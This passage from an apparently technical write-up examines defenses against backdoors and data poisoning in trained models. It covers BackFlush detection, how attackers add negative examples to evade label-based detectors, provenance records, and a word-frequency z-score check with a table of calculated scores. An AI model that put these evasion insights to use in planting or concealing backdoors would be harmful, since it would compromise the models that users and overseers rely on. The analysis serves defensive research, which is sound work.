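BackFlush also tests whether a model has a backdoor. The defender tries to plant a new one in both the suspect model and a clean reference model. If the suspect's initial loss is much lower than the reference model's, the method treats the suspect as backdoored. This takes little computing, but a defender with only the suspect model can't use it. In the experiment, the researchers made the existing and new backdoors from two parts of the same dataset, so the suspect's lower loss may only reflect familiarity with that kind of data.

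The triggers in these tests were typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns. The tests did not include negative examples, so it is unclear whether the method can remove a backdoor that responds only to an exact combination of words. A model trained to ignore partial triggers might also be slower to learn a new backdoor, which would make the detection test less useful.

### Finding the negative examples themselves

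Negative examples give a defender more doctored data to find. One detector tested by Qi and colleagues looks for unnatural fine detail in images and ignores their labels. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, it found only 6.1% of the poison, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.8% on unpoisoned data to 10.8%. Negative examples made up 10% of the data, so the detector probably flagged nearly all of them. These count as mistakes in the scoring, but a defender who looked at the flagged images might have discovered the attack.

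Records of where the data came from could expose negative examples in text. With the 2021 ratios, an attacker adds seven examples in total for each poisoned one. If the dataset records who supplied each review, a defender may notice a contributor whose reviews keep using the same few words, even if the labels look balanced. But an attacker could spread the reviews over many accounts, and text collected from the web often has no reliable record of its author. A checksum can show that a dataset hasn't changed since publication, but not that it was clean to begin with. Abbasi and colleagues recommend provenance controls mainly against tampered models.

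A defender can also compare how often each word appears in the training data and in a trusted collection of similar texts. If a word appears in a share r of the trusted texts and in x of the N training texts, its frequency score is:

z = (x − N·r) / sqrt( N·r·(1 − r) )

Negative examples raise this score but lower the z-score based on labels. The table shows both scores for 10,000 texts with balanced labels, 100 of them poisoned. The figures are calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that the attacker inserts the word into existing texts that didn't already contain it and that the word's natural frequency matches its frequency in the trusted collection.

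| Negative examples containing the word | Word in 0.5% of trusted texts: label score | Word in 0.5% of trusted texts: frequency score | Word in 5% of trusted texts: label score | Word in 5% of trusted texts: frequency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | 14 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 28 | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| 400 | 4.3 | 71 | 3.2 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 156 | 2.5 | 50 |

The row with 400 negative examples uses the 2021 ratio of four negative examples for each poisoned example that contains the word. For the rarer word, this roughly halves the label score but multiplies the frequency score by five. Adding negative examples to avoid detection by label counts therefore makes the attacker easier to find by counting words.

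Real collections differ much more than the formula assumes, so many harmless words will also have high scores. An older sample from the same source would be a better comparison than general text, if the defender has reason to trust it. Yang et al., Zhang et al. and Huang et al. tested neither this check nor provenance records against their attacks, so the check's false alarm rate on such data is unknown.

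Common words are the hardest triggers to detect. In the table, a word that appears in 5% of ordinary texts scores low on both measures even without negative examples. However, Li and colleagues found that more common single-word triggers require more poisoned data, which would raise both scores again.
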